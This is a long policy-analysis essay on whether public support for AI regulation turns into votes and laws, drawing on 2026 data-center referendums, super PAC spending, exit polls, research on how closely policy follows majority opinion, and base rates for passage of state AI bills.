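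Leicht and the post still agree that public opinion blocks policies more effectively than it shapes new ones. Leicht describes how artists, safety campaigners and others with little in common helped defeat proposals to suspend state AI laws, then disagreed about what to do instead. A poll showing that people distrust AI is therefore stronger evidence that an unpopular plan to deregulate it will fail than that any particular safety bill will pass.

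## What people do about AI: use, referendums and votes for candidates

Polls measure what people say they want (stated preference), while votes, purchases and use show what people want through their actions (revealed preference). By December 2026 Americans had acted on AI by using or avoiding it, voting in local referendums on data centers, and choosing between candidates who had taken positions on it. The referendums are the best test of the polls, because voters decide a single question and their answer has consequences. Use of AI and votes for candidates are much harder to interpret.

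### Using AI and wanting it regulated

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 79% of adults said they had used AI in the past month, and 34% said they had used it many times or almost every day. When asked about AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, 39% expected it to be negative, 18% positive and 35% an equal mix. Heavier users were more hopeful, but most of them wanted more regulation.

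| Share of each group | Never used AI (21% of adults) | Used it once to a few times (45%) | Used it many times or almost daily (34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative effect on the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive effect | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

The heaviest users were 25 points less likely than non-users to expect harm, but only eight points less likely to want more regulation. The figures imply that about 53% of all adults both used AI and thought the government had done too little to regulate it, which is more than three-quarters of everyone who wanted more regulation.

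People can use AI and consistently want it regulated, just as drivers can want speed limits. Someone who gives up chatbots loses their benefits but does nothing to prevent job losses or AI-assisted fraud, because everyone else carries on. A rule binds everyone, so a person can reasonably want one while continuing to use AI. Many people also have little choice, because their employer expects them to use it. People expect AI to help in some areas and do harm in others. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to help medical research, while 58% expected it to hurt employment and 69% expected it to hurt privacy.

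A person who tells a pollster that chatbots need age checks, then moves to a rival service to avoid one, actually contradicts their survey answer, because avoiding the inconvenience mattered more to them than the safeguard. The same is true of someone who supports safety testing but won't wait a few extra months for a tested model, or who votes against a rule they said they favoured. AI companies could measure some of this by tracking whether customers leave when a safeguard makes a product slower or more restrictive, which a survey question about how often people use AI can't measure.

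Between Annenberg's early spring and summer waves, the share of people using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who never used it rose from 16% to 21%. Both changes are a little larger than sampling error would usually produce. Summer holidays may explain them better than people acting on their worries about AI. The share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise over the same months, and daily use among people under 30 fell from 25% to 14%, although that group contained only about 200 respondents.

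### The November votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a report for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them:

- five full bans, in California, Florida and Ohio
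- twelve partial bans, in Kansas, Maine and Ohio
- three six-month moratoriums in Maine
- two zoning rules in Ohio
- two requirements for voter approval of large developments, in Ohio and Wisconsin
- two advisory votes in Illinois
- one rule in Perry, Ohio, that developers seeking tax breaks must provide a financial guarantee

Voters also defeated thirteen measures that would have helped data centers, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio, and seven advisory questions in which a yes vote supported development.

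Lundry, a pollster who built a tracker for the election, counts 47 data center ballot measures in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), of which the side favouring restrictions won 46. Much of the difference from other lists seems to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums. The tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), explains that Maine does not report local questions centrally and that counts had to come from each town, so other lists may have missed some.

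The side favoring restrictions won a median share of 77%, and 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast across all the measures. It won 88% in Morgan County, Illinois, where more than 10,000 people voted. Lundry's averages show that support varied with what voters were deciding.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory questions on whether to welcome data centers | 10 | 81% |
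| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Procedural rules that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial guarantee (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |

Lundry also argues that the words "data center" mattered on the ballot, because the side favoring restrictions averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used them and 64% in the nine that did not. The table suggests that voters instead responded to whether they understood that a measure concerned a data center, even if it didn't use the words. Five of the nine were the procedural rules, and for all nine to average 64%, the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four were probably the Wilmington rezonings, where everyone in town knew what the land was for. Even the procedural rules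 that passed got much less support. Grove City, Ohio, approved a public vote on large developments with 55%, and Sprigg Township, Ohio, adopted zoning with 53% of 627 ballots.

The one measure that failed was also about procedure. Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 819 people, voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city could approve large industrial projects. Greenwood (2026) reports that the measure would not have affected the data center Applied Digital was already building there, so the article's title, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, is misleading. The mayor said the rules would also have covered other businesses and would have cost too much for a small city.

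Supporters of the Harwood measure blame the campaign against it. According to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), the local chamber of commerce joined a coalition of residents that paid for mailers urging a no vote. Michael Swartz, one of the measure's backers, complained that a rewritten ballot summary made it sound more burdensome, and said that a voter who read only the summary would probably have rejected it. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 also described a safety rule by its burdens. Harwood is one town with 430 voters, and its data center was going ahead whatever the result, so the vote cannot show how much the mailers or the summary mattered.

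### How well the polls matched the votes

Opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while support fell from 21% to 14% and the share choosing neither fell from 30% to 25%.

Opposition in the spring survey was 49%, far below the 73% that the restricting side won in November, but voters could not choose "neither". Among people who took a side, opposition was 70% in spring and 81% in summer. The November share falls between the two, whether measured by the pooled 73% or the median 77%. If the neutral group in the summer survey had voted and split evenly, opposition would have been 73%, the same as the pooled result. On this evidence, the polls matched the vote fairly closely, provided that people with no preference are left out or divided equally.

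The middle option also explains why pollsters appeared to disagree in the spring. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites a March Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center, while Annenberg found 49% opposed at about the same time. Among Annenberg's respondents who took a side, seven in ten were also opposed.

Distance from the data center mattered more. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A poll about data centers in general would have badly underestimated the local vote against them. A statewide poll did better in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October survey from Bowling Green State University in which 71% favoured a temporary ban on construction.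 Opponents of data centers won all 21 of Ohio's local votes in November.

The match is surprising because polls are usually unreliable when people know little about an issue and often change their answers, and both were true of data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported in June that few Americans said they knew a lot about them. Among the people Annenberg interviewed in both spring and summer, the correlation between their two answers on local data centers was a moderate 0.55, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The correlation for AI's expected effect on the country was higher, at 0.64. Many people changed their answers on data centers in those four months, but on average they moved further towards opposition, so the votes were still landslides.

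#### Where the measures came from

The towns that voted were not typical of the country, which weakens this comparison. A local measure usually reaches the ballot because residents who dislike a project collect signatures. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 66% to 34% in April for a public vote on large tax-incentive districts, and Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) describes a grassroots group there that gathered 1,000 signatures. MultiState, a government-relations firm, links the wave of local measures to the Maine governor's veto of a state moratorium, after which communities around the country took up the issue themselves.

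Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* shows how much organisation it took to get a measure on the ballot. Opponents in Wilmington needed 1,122 valid signatures, 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor, and filed 1,529. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 they needed. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that tax incentives for a data center could not be put to a referendum. A campaign for a statewide ban in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures. Referendum results therefore mostly leave out places where opposition is weak or the rules are unhelpful.

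The selection problem could hide an overstatement in the polls. If the towns with measures were ten points more hostile to data centers than the average town, a national poll that matched their votes would overstate how strongly the average town would vote against them by ten points. Nobody can rule this out without polling a town shortly before its own referendum. The effect may be modest, because the exit polls, which cover voters everywhere, found 76% opposed to a data center in their community. That figure is close to the local results, which suggests that the voting towns are not very unusual, unless people also exaggerate their opposition to pollsters.

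### Background checks and the pull of the status quo

Gun policy is a well-known case of poll support shrinking in a referendum. In 2016, national polls found well over 80% support for background checks on private gun sales. That November, Nevada voters passed a measure requiring them with just over 50% of the vote, and a similar measure in Maine failed with about 48%. Gun owners' groups had campaigned against both, and voters were judging a particular legal text instead of a principle.

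Jonathan Robinson of Catalist, a political data firm, and the political scientists John Sides and Christopher Warshaw compared issue polls with ballot results more widely. In *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, a podcast for the Niskanen Center think tank, Grossmann says they found that opinion in a state is related to how it votes, but that large majorities shrink substantially at the ballot box. Catalist's *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* (2021) adds that issue polls lean towards neither party, but that ballot results are biased towards the status quo. Left-leaning proposals such as gun control do worse than polls suggest in the more Democratic states, as do conservative proposals in very Republican ones.

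Polls do not always overstate support. An article in The Fulcrum, a news site on democratic reform, reports that polls on abortion rights, adjusted for each state's makeup, matched the results of five ballot measures. In Maine, 86% voted to ban foreign spending on elections and ballot measures, while an earlier national survey had found 79% support. People have had decades to form a view on abortion, and few voters stand to lose from a ban on foreign election money. Background checks, by contrast, imposed a requirement on a large group of gun owners who cared intensely about the issue.

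The status quo probably helped the opponents of data centers. Voting against a data center means voting to keep the nearby land as it is, even when the measure itself is a new law. Lundry's averages also show a small effect of the legal status quo. The restricting side averaged 80% across the 16 advisory and single-project votes, in 13 of which "no" was the answer that opposed data centers. It averaged 73% across the 25 bans and moratoriums, which needed a "yes".

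A law requiring AI companies to test their models would change current practice, run to many pages and face well-funded opponents, so background checks may be a closer precedent for it than data centers are. If support fell as much as it did in Nevada and Maine, by more than thirty points, a proposal with 78% support would end up below half. That is a pessimistic case, because AI testing has no opposing group of voters comparable to the gun owners who mobilised against background checks, though AI companies can buy a good deal of advertising.

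### Alex Bores and the super PACs

The most expensive test of AI regulation's appeal to voters was Alex Bores's run in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on the most advanced AI models. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

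Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together these are a little more than Sledge's total, perhaps because of later filings.

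Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. A voter who cared only about that issue could have chosen either candidate, so the result was not clearly a defeat for AI regulation. The AI networks spent more supporting Bores than opposing him, which makes it hard to say that industry money decided the result. Writing an AI law and having heavy spending behind him were not enough for Bores to win the Democratic primary. The race provides very little evidence about whether voters would punish a candidate who opposed AI regulation, because neither of the leading candidates did.

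Sledge found that the AI networks then retreated, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Stan notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. People with a great deal at stake apparently expected public opinion to lose them votes, which is some evidence that it might. But a super PAC can also avoid close races because backing safe winners is a cheaper way to gain allies in Congress.

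The November results seemed to confirm that the industry was toxic. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted twelve competitive races that had been called by the day after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine, won two and had a mixed result in one. These PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of these races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

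Most of that money had nothing to do with AI. More than $64 million of the losing total was crypto spending on a single race, the Ohio Senate contest that Sherrod Brown won. Crypto groups were also the only industry spenders White lists in the lost races for the Texas Senate seat and Wisconsin's 1st District. The AI money in these races came from both camps. Public First had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost in November, and one of the two winners was a Colorado Democrat whose opponent Public First had spent $600,000 against. The nine losses therefore cannot all be counted as victories for AI regulation, although Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

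The most relevant race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where the candidates differed on something voters could recognise. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, the most they spent on any competitive general election race. The Democrat Annie Andrews won after calling her "Data Center Darline". But Democrats won all nine of the races that White lists as losses for the industry, in states as different as Maine and Kansas, and AI was not the main reason.

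### What the exit polls found

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters in exit polls opposed having a data center built in their community, both nationally and in every Senate battleground. Over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their choice. Lundry gives the CBS figure for opposition as 76%, with 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed. NBC's exit poll also found 76%, but this is probably the same finding, because the two networks have shared one exit poll in recent elections.

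Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, but most would have done so even if the issue had changed no votes, because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers. The 62% of Republicans who opposed a local data center are a better test. If the issue were decisive, many of them should have voted for another party, but CBS found that Republicans still voted predominantly for their own.

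Estimates of how many votes data centers influenced depend heavily on the question asked. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but 90% said the same of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about one in four called data centers crucial. Just before the election, 3% of registered voters named data centers as their most important issue in a survey by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for.

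TrueDot also ran a split-sample experiment on its 1,952 respondents. It asked one half directly how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason to be careful with the 3%, but the 24-point gap comes from the wording because respondents were randomly assigned. Exit-poll questions that offer degrees of importance probably overstate influence in the same way, since most people will say an issue mattered at least somewhat if the pollster assumes it did.

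The Democrats' national win makes it even harder to tell whether attacking data centers won votes. CBS News (2026) attributes the win largely to the economy. Voters who thought the economy was bad, or who said their finances had worsened over two years, backed Democrats for the House. A Democratic candidate who attacked data centers and won might have won by the same margin without mentioning them. Brown ran advertisements calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Iowa and Kansas.

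Comparing Democratic candidates with each other would remove most of the effect of the national swing. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an analysis of campaign advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats with little to distinguish them. Democrats in harder races may also have been more willing to try the issue, in which case their worse results would not show whether it helped or hurt them. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a 21-point Democratic advantage on data centers among battleground voters, in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power. That advantage does not show that people voted for Democrats because of data centers.

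A referendum separates the issue from the party. A Republican who opposes a nearby data center can vote against it and for a Republican senator on the same ballot. In a congressional election, the same voter has to choose between the issue and the party, and usually chooses the party. So an opinion shared by three-quarters of voters can decide a zoning dispute without detectably affecting who is elected to the legislature.

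### Which preferences have reached the ballot

The AI preference that clearly carries over into votes is opposition to a particular nearby building whose costs people expect to see. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry about data centers was higher electricity bills, at 23%, while harms from AI itself got 15%. Lundry concludes that voters were mainly protesting about the cost of living, and that data centers were the part of it they could vote against. Monterey Park, California, which banned data centers in June by 10,321 votes to 1,362, fits this pattern. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* treats the vote as a sign of local resistance to AI infrastructure, and the measure did not limit AI itself.

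None of the measures that Bonatesta lists concerned how companies build, test or release AI models. No comparable vote has therefore tested support for safety audits, federal oversight or a pause, and the landslides against data centers are little help in predicting one. The procedural measures may be a better guide, since most AI safety bills also deal with procedure, such as plans, reviews, disclosures and written findings. Those five measures averaged 51%, or 57% without Harwood, more than twenty points below the measures against specific projects. Five small-town votes on land use are weak evidence of how a vote on AI safety would go, but they are a reason to expect less support than the 70% or 80% that pollsters report.

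## How far legislators follow majority opinion

Residents who voted on data centers made the decision themselves, but an AI safety law has to pass a legislature. Political scientists use two measures of how closely legislatures follow public opinion. Responsiveness is how much a policy's chance of adoption rises as public support rises. Congruence is agreement between what a majority wants and what the law says. Suppose support for a rule ranges from 55% to 75% across ten states, and only the five most supportive states adopt it. Support perfectly predicts which states adopt the rule, so responsiveness is high, yet half the states have gone against their own majority. An advocate who cites a poll as proof that a bill can pass is assuming congruence, but research finds much more responsiveness than congruence.

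### How often the law matches the majority

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips published the best-known study of how closely American state laws follow public opinion in 2012. Few pollsters survey all fifty states on the same question, so Lax and Phillips estimated state opinion from national polls. They modelled how answers varied with age, race, education and place, then weighted the results to each state's population. They did this for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, health care and law enforcement, and compared the estimates with each state's laws. States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but the law matched majority opinion only about half the time.

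Matsusaka, in *Popular Control of Public Policy*, found a slightly better record on ten prominent issues. States had the policy most of their citizens preferred 59% of the time, nine percentage points more often than if they had chosen at random. Both studies count a match when a state has a law that the majority wants or lacks one that the majority opposes. A new AI rule can only produce the first kind of match, which is harder because it requires passing a law.

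A later study, Matsusaka (2024), used referendum results instead of polls to measure majority opinion. In some states, citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law that the legislature has passed. The study compared 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 such laws in nine states with majority opinion in each legislator's district, and found that legislators had voted with the majority 66% of the time. This avoids the problem of question wording, because legislators and voters judged the same law. But referendums happen only when opponents are angry enough to organise, so legislators may follow the majority more often on routine bills. Matsusaka (2025), the published version of the study, cites several earlier studies in which specific policies matched majority opinion only about half the time.

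Lax and Phillips found that policy matches majority opinion more often on salient issues, the ones people care about. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up on seven health and immigration policies, found that states were more likely to change a policy to suit the majority when the majority was lopsided. Paul Burstein's 2003 review, which coded the results of studies in major journals, concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that salience strengthens this effect, and that the effect remains strong after allowing for the activities of organised groups. Burstein was cautious about generalising these conclusions. Researchers mostly study prominent issues, so the published effects are probably larger than those for obscure ones. AI regulation has a lopsided majority but low salience, since few voters rank AI among their top issues.

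### Whose opinion counts

Martin Gilens collected polling on 1,779 proposed changes to national policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one, Gilens estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the change happened within four years. In 2014 Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that affluent people and business groups had substantial influence over policy while average citizens had little or none. They also reported that proposed changes favoured by a narrow majority happened about 30% of the time, and those favoured by 80% happened about 43% of the time.

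Critics have mostly attacked the conclusion about influence. In *When do the Rich Win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined how often the rich get their way. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) quotes their finding that the rich and the middle class agree on more than 90% of issues, and that when they disagree, the rich win only slightly more often.

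Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identifies a flaw in the method. Opinion at different incomes is so similar that Gilens could not easily tell which group policy was following, so one of the main analyses kept only the policies on which two groups differed by more than ten points. This splits the data into policies that the affluent like more and policies that the poor like more. An invented example shows the trouble:

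| Policies | Support among the poor | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent like them more | 20% | 30% |
| Affluent like them more | 40% | 40% |
| Poor like them more | 60% | 25% |
| Poor like them more | 80% | 35% |

Within each pair, adoption is 10 points higher when support among the poor is 20 points higher. But a straight line fitted through all four rows is flat, so a researcher who pooled them would conclude that the poor have no influence. Enns shows that this problem, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs in Gilens's data, and that the same method would imply that Congress ignored women, independents and Democrats for two decades, which is hard to believe.

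Enns does not claim the opposite. In simulations where policy followed only the affluent, the corrected method still made the poor look influential, because the two groups' opinions are so closely correlated. The data therefore cannot show which income group influences policy. They also do not measure the very rich, since the 90th percentile of family income was about $155,000 in 2022. This matters for AI policy because the donors with the most at stake are much wealthier.

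The data can show how the public as a whole compares with organised interests. Enns fitted a model that included public support and the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Going from the least to the most popular proposal multiplied the odds of adoption by about 22. Going from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support multiplied them by about 11, and the same change among mass-membership groups by about 3. The difference between the public and business is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that both matter. This criticism doesn't affect the adoption rates of 30% and 43%, which come from simply counting the proposals that were adopted.

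### What legislators think voters want

Some of the gap between opinion and law may come from legislators misjudging opinion. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) draws on 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014 in which American politicians estimated support for various policies in their own districts. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by more than 20 points on issues such as gun control, and Republicans made larger errors. In districts where most people favoured same-sex marriage, Republican politicians believed on average that voters opposed it by three to one.

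Politicians' estimates of constituent opinion closely followed real differences between districts, but on average they were too conservative. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative set of constituents. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. Pilet et al. (2023) found a similar conservative bias in most of the 866 representatives they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, so contact from American Republicans cannot be the whole explanation.

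It isn't clear which way this bias would skew legislators' perceptions of public opinion on AI, because AI has no settled party lines. If they see regulation as a left-wing cause, they probably underestimate support for it. A simpler error, overestimating how much the public shares one's own views, may matter more. According to a Niskanen Center podcast summary, Alexander Furnas found that unelected elites, including government officials, lobbyists and journalists, all make this error. A committee aide who thinks AI rules are premature may assume that voters agree.

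If legislators depart from majority opinion because they misjudge it, sending them a good poll should help, and in one experiment it did. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. The results were apparently useful even though they were rough, with an average of about 153 respondents in each of the 70 state House districts and a margin of error of around eight points.

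In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 state legislators to use an online dashboard of opinion in their districts, built from a large national survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, 11% opened it in one experiment and 2.3% in the other. Those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

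The two studies differ in ways that probably explain the results:

- **Delivery.** Butler and Nickerson sent the figures to legislators. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to go and look, and few did.
- **Timing.** The New Mexico results concerned proposals that legislators were about to vote on. The dashboard was a general resource, with no decision attached.
- **Subject.** Few politicians have a fixed position on a governor's summer spending plan. On the salient issues that the dashboard covered, most had taken sides years earlier, and one poll was unlikely to move them.
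- **Outcome.** Butler and Nickerson measured votes, while Kalla and Porter measured the accuracy of beliefs. A legislator might use a poll as cover for a vote without remembering the numbers.

Low take-up also makes an effect hard to detect. If only 11% of invited legislators see the figures and those legislators become nine points more accurate, the average across everyone invited rises by about one point. So the later experiments are good evidence that legislators don't seek out polls, but weaker evidence that polls have no effect on those who read them.

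AI looks more like the New Mexico case, because most legislators have no long record on it to defend. But advocates usually send national polls from groups with a known position, whereas Butler and Nickerson, both academics, offered each legislator a figure for their own district. Calls from constituents may be more persuasive than either kind of poll. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls changed how legislators voted.

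### What officials themselves think about AI

Legislators might also ignore majorities because they disagree with them. The most direct evidence on AI comes from local government. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

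That 74% is close to the 70% of the public who backed an FDA-style AI regulator in the Rethink Priorities poll that same spring, although the questions differed. The officials' question also used an agree/disagree format, which tends to inflate support. As with the public, support fell as proposals became more specific. About 72% of officials thought rules ensuring that AI systems are safe, robust and fair would be beneficial, but only 52% thought the same of auditing hiring systems for bias.

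Officials and voters may be further apart on how to respond to job losses. Among officials, 24% thought a universal basic income would be beneficial and 58% disagreed, whereas respondents to The Argument's 2026 poll said they would support one if AI did widespread harm. The parties agreed more about AI's effects than about policy, which suggests that Republicans and Democrats can share a concern about AI without supporting the same bill.

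In the survey, 52% of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. The survey is more than three years old and left out state legislators and members of Congress, who face far more lobbying. Still, most of the Republicans in the sample favoured regulation, which makes it hard to blame the lack of AI laws on politicians who dislike regulation in principle. A well-prepared lobbyist can easily make a poorly informed legislator who vaguely favours rules worry about the details.

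### Where popular bills die

A committee chair can usually stop a bill by never scheduling it. No vote takes place, so voters have no record to hold against legislators. In California, the appropriations committees decide the fate of hundreds of bills at a single hearing, often without explanation. SB 1047 got through its hearing in August 2024, but with amendments that narrowed it.

Organised opponents exert much of their influence at these early stages, and Enns's model allows a rough estimate of how much they matter. If support in Gilens's data ran from about 5% to 95%, and neutrality sits halfway along the scale for business groups, then raising public support from 60% to 80% would multiply the odds of adoption by about 1.7. Moving business groups from united opposition to neutrality would multiply the odds by about 3.3. These estimates are rough and depend on my two assumptions, but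 they suggest why sponsors will weaken a popular bill to placate an industry.

Governors can veto bills that pass the legislature, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each chamber, and legislators there have not done it since around 1980. Seifter (2021), in *Countermajoritarian Legislatures*, argues that legislatures are usually the least majoritarian branch of state government. In the vast majority of states, a party with clear or probable minority support has controlled the legislature at some point in recent memory, whereas voters choose governors statewide. SB 1047 does not fit this pattern, since the legislature passed the bill and the governor, elected by the whole state, stopped it.

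Most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The 21 least populous states have about a ninth of the country's people but 42 senators, enough to block a bill if they voted together, which they rarely do. *Senate Countermajoritarianism*, a study of votes from 1789 to 2022, examines how the 60-vote rule can worsen or offset the advantage of small states. On AI, the 60-vote rule is probably a larger obstacle than that advantage, because support for regulation doesn't seem to differ much between small and large states. *The Neglected Value of Effective Government* reports that Congress was deadlocked on 70% of salient issues several times in the past twenty years, compared with 30% to 40% in the 1970s.

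AI bills face the added difficulty that it is unclear whether states or Congress should write the rules. A state legislator can argue that the subject belongs to Congress, and a member of Congress can argue that a national law needs more time. Both arguments are reasonable, but together they leave the law unchanged. Many voters are also unsure who should write the rules, so they give legislators little guidance.

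These obstacles favour the status quo because a bill fails if it loses at any stage. If a bill must pass a committee and a floor vote in each of two chambers and then be signed by a governor, and has an 80% chance at each of these five stages, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since a bill that wins easily at one stage is likely to do well at the next.

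### Britain, where a government can pass almost anything

A bill can be stopped at far fewer points in the United Kingdom. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024, on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. The public also favoured regulation. In a survey later that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a harmful AI product.

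By the end of 2025 British ministers had not introduced the promised AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. Chris Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had proposed his own bill to create an AI authority, but such bills rarely become law without government backing. The obstacle was the government's control of the agenda, and few voters cared enough about AI for the delay to hurt it politically. American veto points therefore can't be the only reason popular AI rules stall.

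### A starting probability

For a policy that would change the law, the adoption rates from Gilens and Page are the best available starting point. A straight line between their two figures puts the chance of adoption within four years at roughly 33% with 60% support and 38% with 70% support. Ten more points of support correspond to about five more points of probability, which is less than many advocates would guess. If the chance is the same every year, 35% over four years is about 10% a year.

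The estimate for AI bills should be lower for several reasons. Gilens counted a policy change as adopted whoever proposed it, so a particular bill has a smaller chance than the policy it contains. His data end in 2002, before the worst of the deadlock in Congress. Adoption is also more likely on salient issues, and AI is not very salient. States may be more promising than Congress, but the finding that their laws match majority opinion 50% to 59% of the time includes all the cases where the majority was content with no law. For a federal AI proposal with 60% or 70% support, if nothing else is known about it, a reasonable starting estimate is therefore about a one in three chance of adoption over four years. For a named bill in a single year, the chance is less than one in ten.

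## State AI bills: what the polls said and what became law

States have now passed, vetoed and repealed enough AI legislation to compare the outcomes with the polls. Since 2024, there has been little sign that more popular bills succeeded more often, or that the laws resemble what pollsters described.

### How many AI bills become law

MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 1,208 AI-related bills introduced in state legislatures in 2025, of which 144, or 12%, became law. In 2024, states enacted 99 of 634, or 16%. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) notes that on average less than 15% of all state bills become law. AI bills therefore pass about as often as bills on other subjects, even though pollsters find large majorities for regulating AI.

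MultiState's count includes bills on self-driving cars, facial recognition, study committees and spending on AI education. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts the pair as two introductions but at most one law, which slightly understates the pass rate. Many states also carry bills over into a second year, so some that had not passed by December 2025 could still pass in 2026.

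Most of the 144 laws ask nothing of AI companies:

| What the 2025 laws do | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes and other specific misuses | 67 | 46% |
| Place duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 20% |
| Place no duties on anyone (study groups, permission for testing) | 27 | 19% |
| Place duties on public agencies only | 22 | 15% |

The bills that advocates poll about usually belong in the second row. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. It counted 210 in 2025, of which legislatures passed 20, a little over 9%. The National Conference of State Legislatures uses a wider definition and counted 589 private-sector bills that year, up from 86 in 2023, according to IAPP (2026), the association of privacy professionals. Dividing MultiState's 28 laws by those 589 bills gives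 about 5%, though the two organisations count differently. A reasonable base rate for passage of a bill that would bind AI companies is therefore 5% to 10% a year.

The 2026 figures are incomplete but similar. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a group that represents startups, reports more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July for New York University's Center on Technology Policy, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The center counted 159 for all of 2025. If states added as many laws in the second half of 2026 as they did a year earlier, the year would end with about 147, roughly a tenth of the bills introduced.

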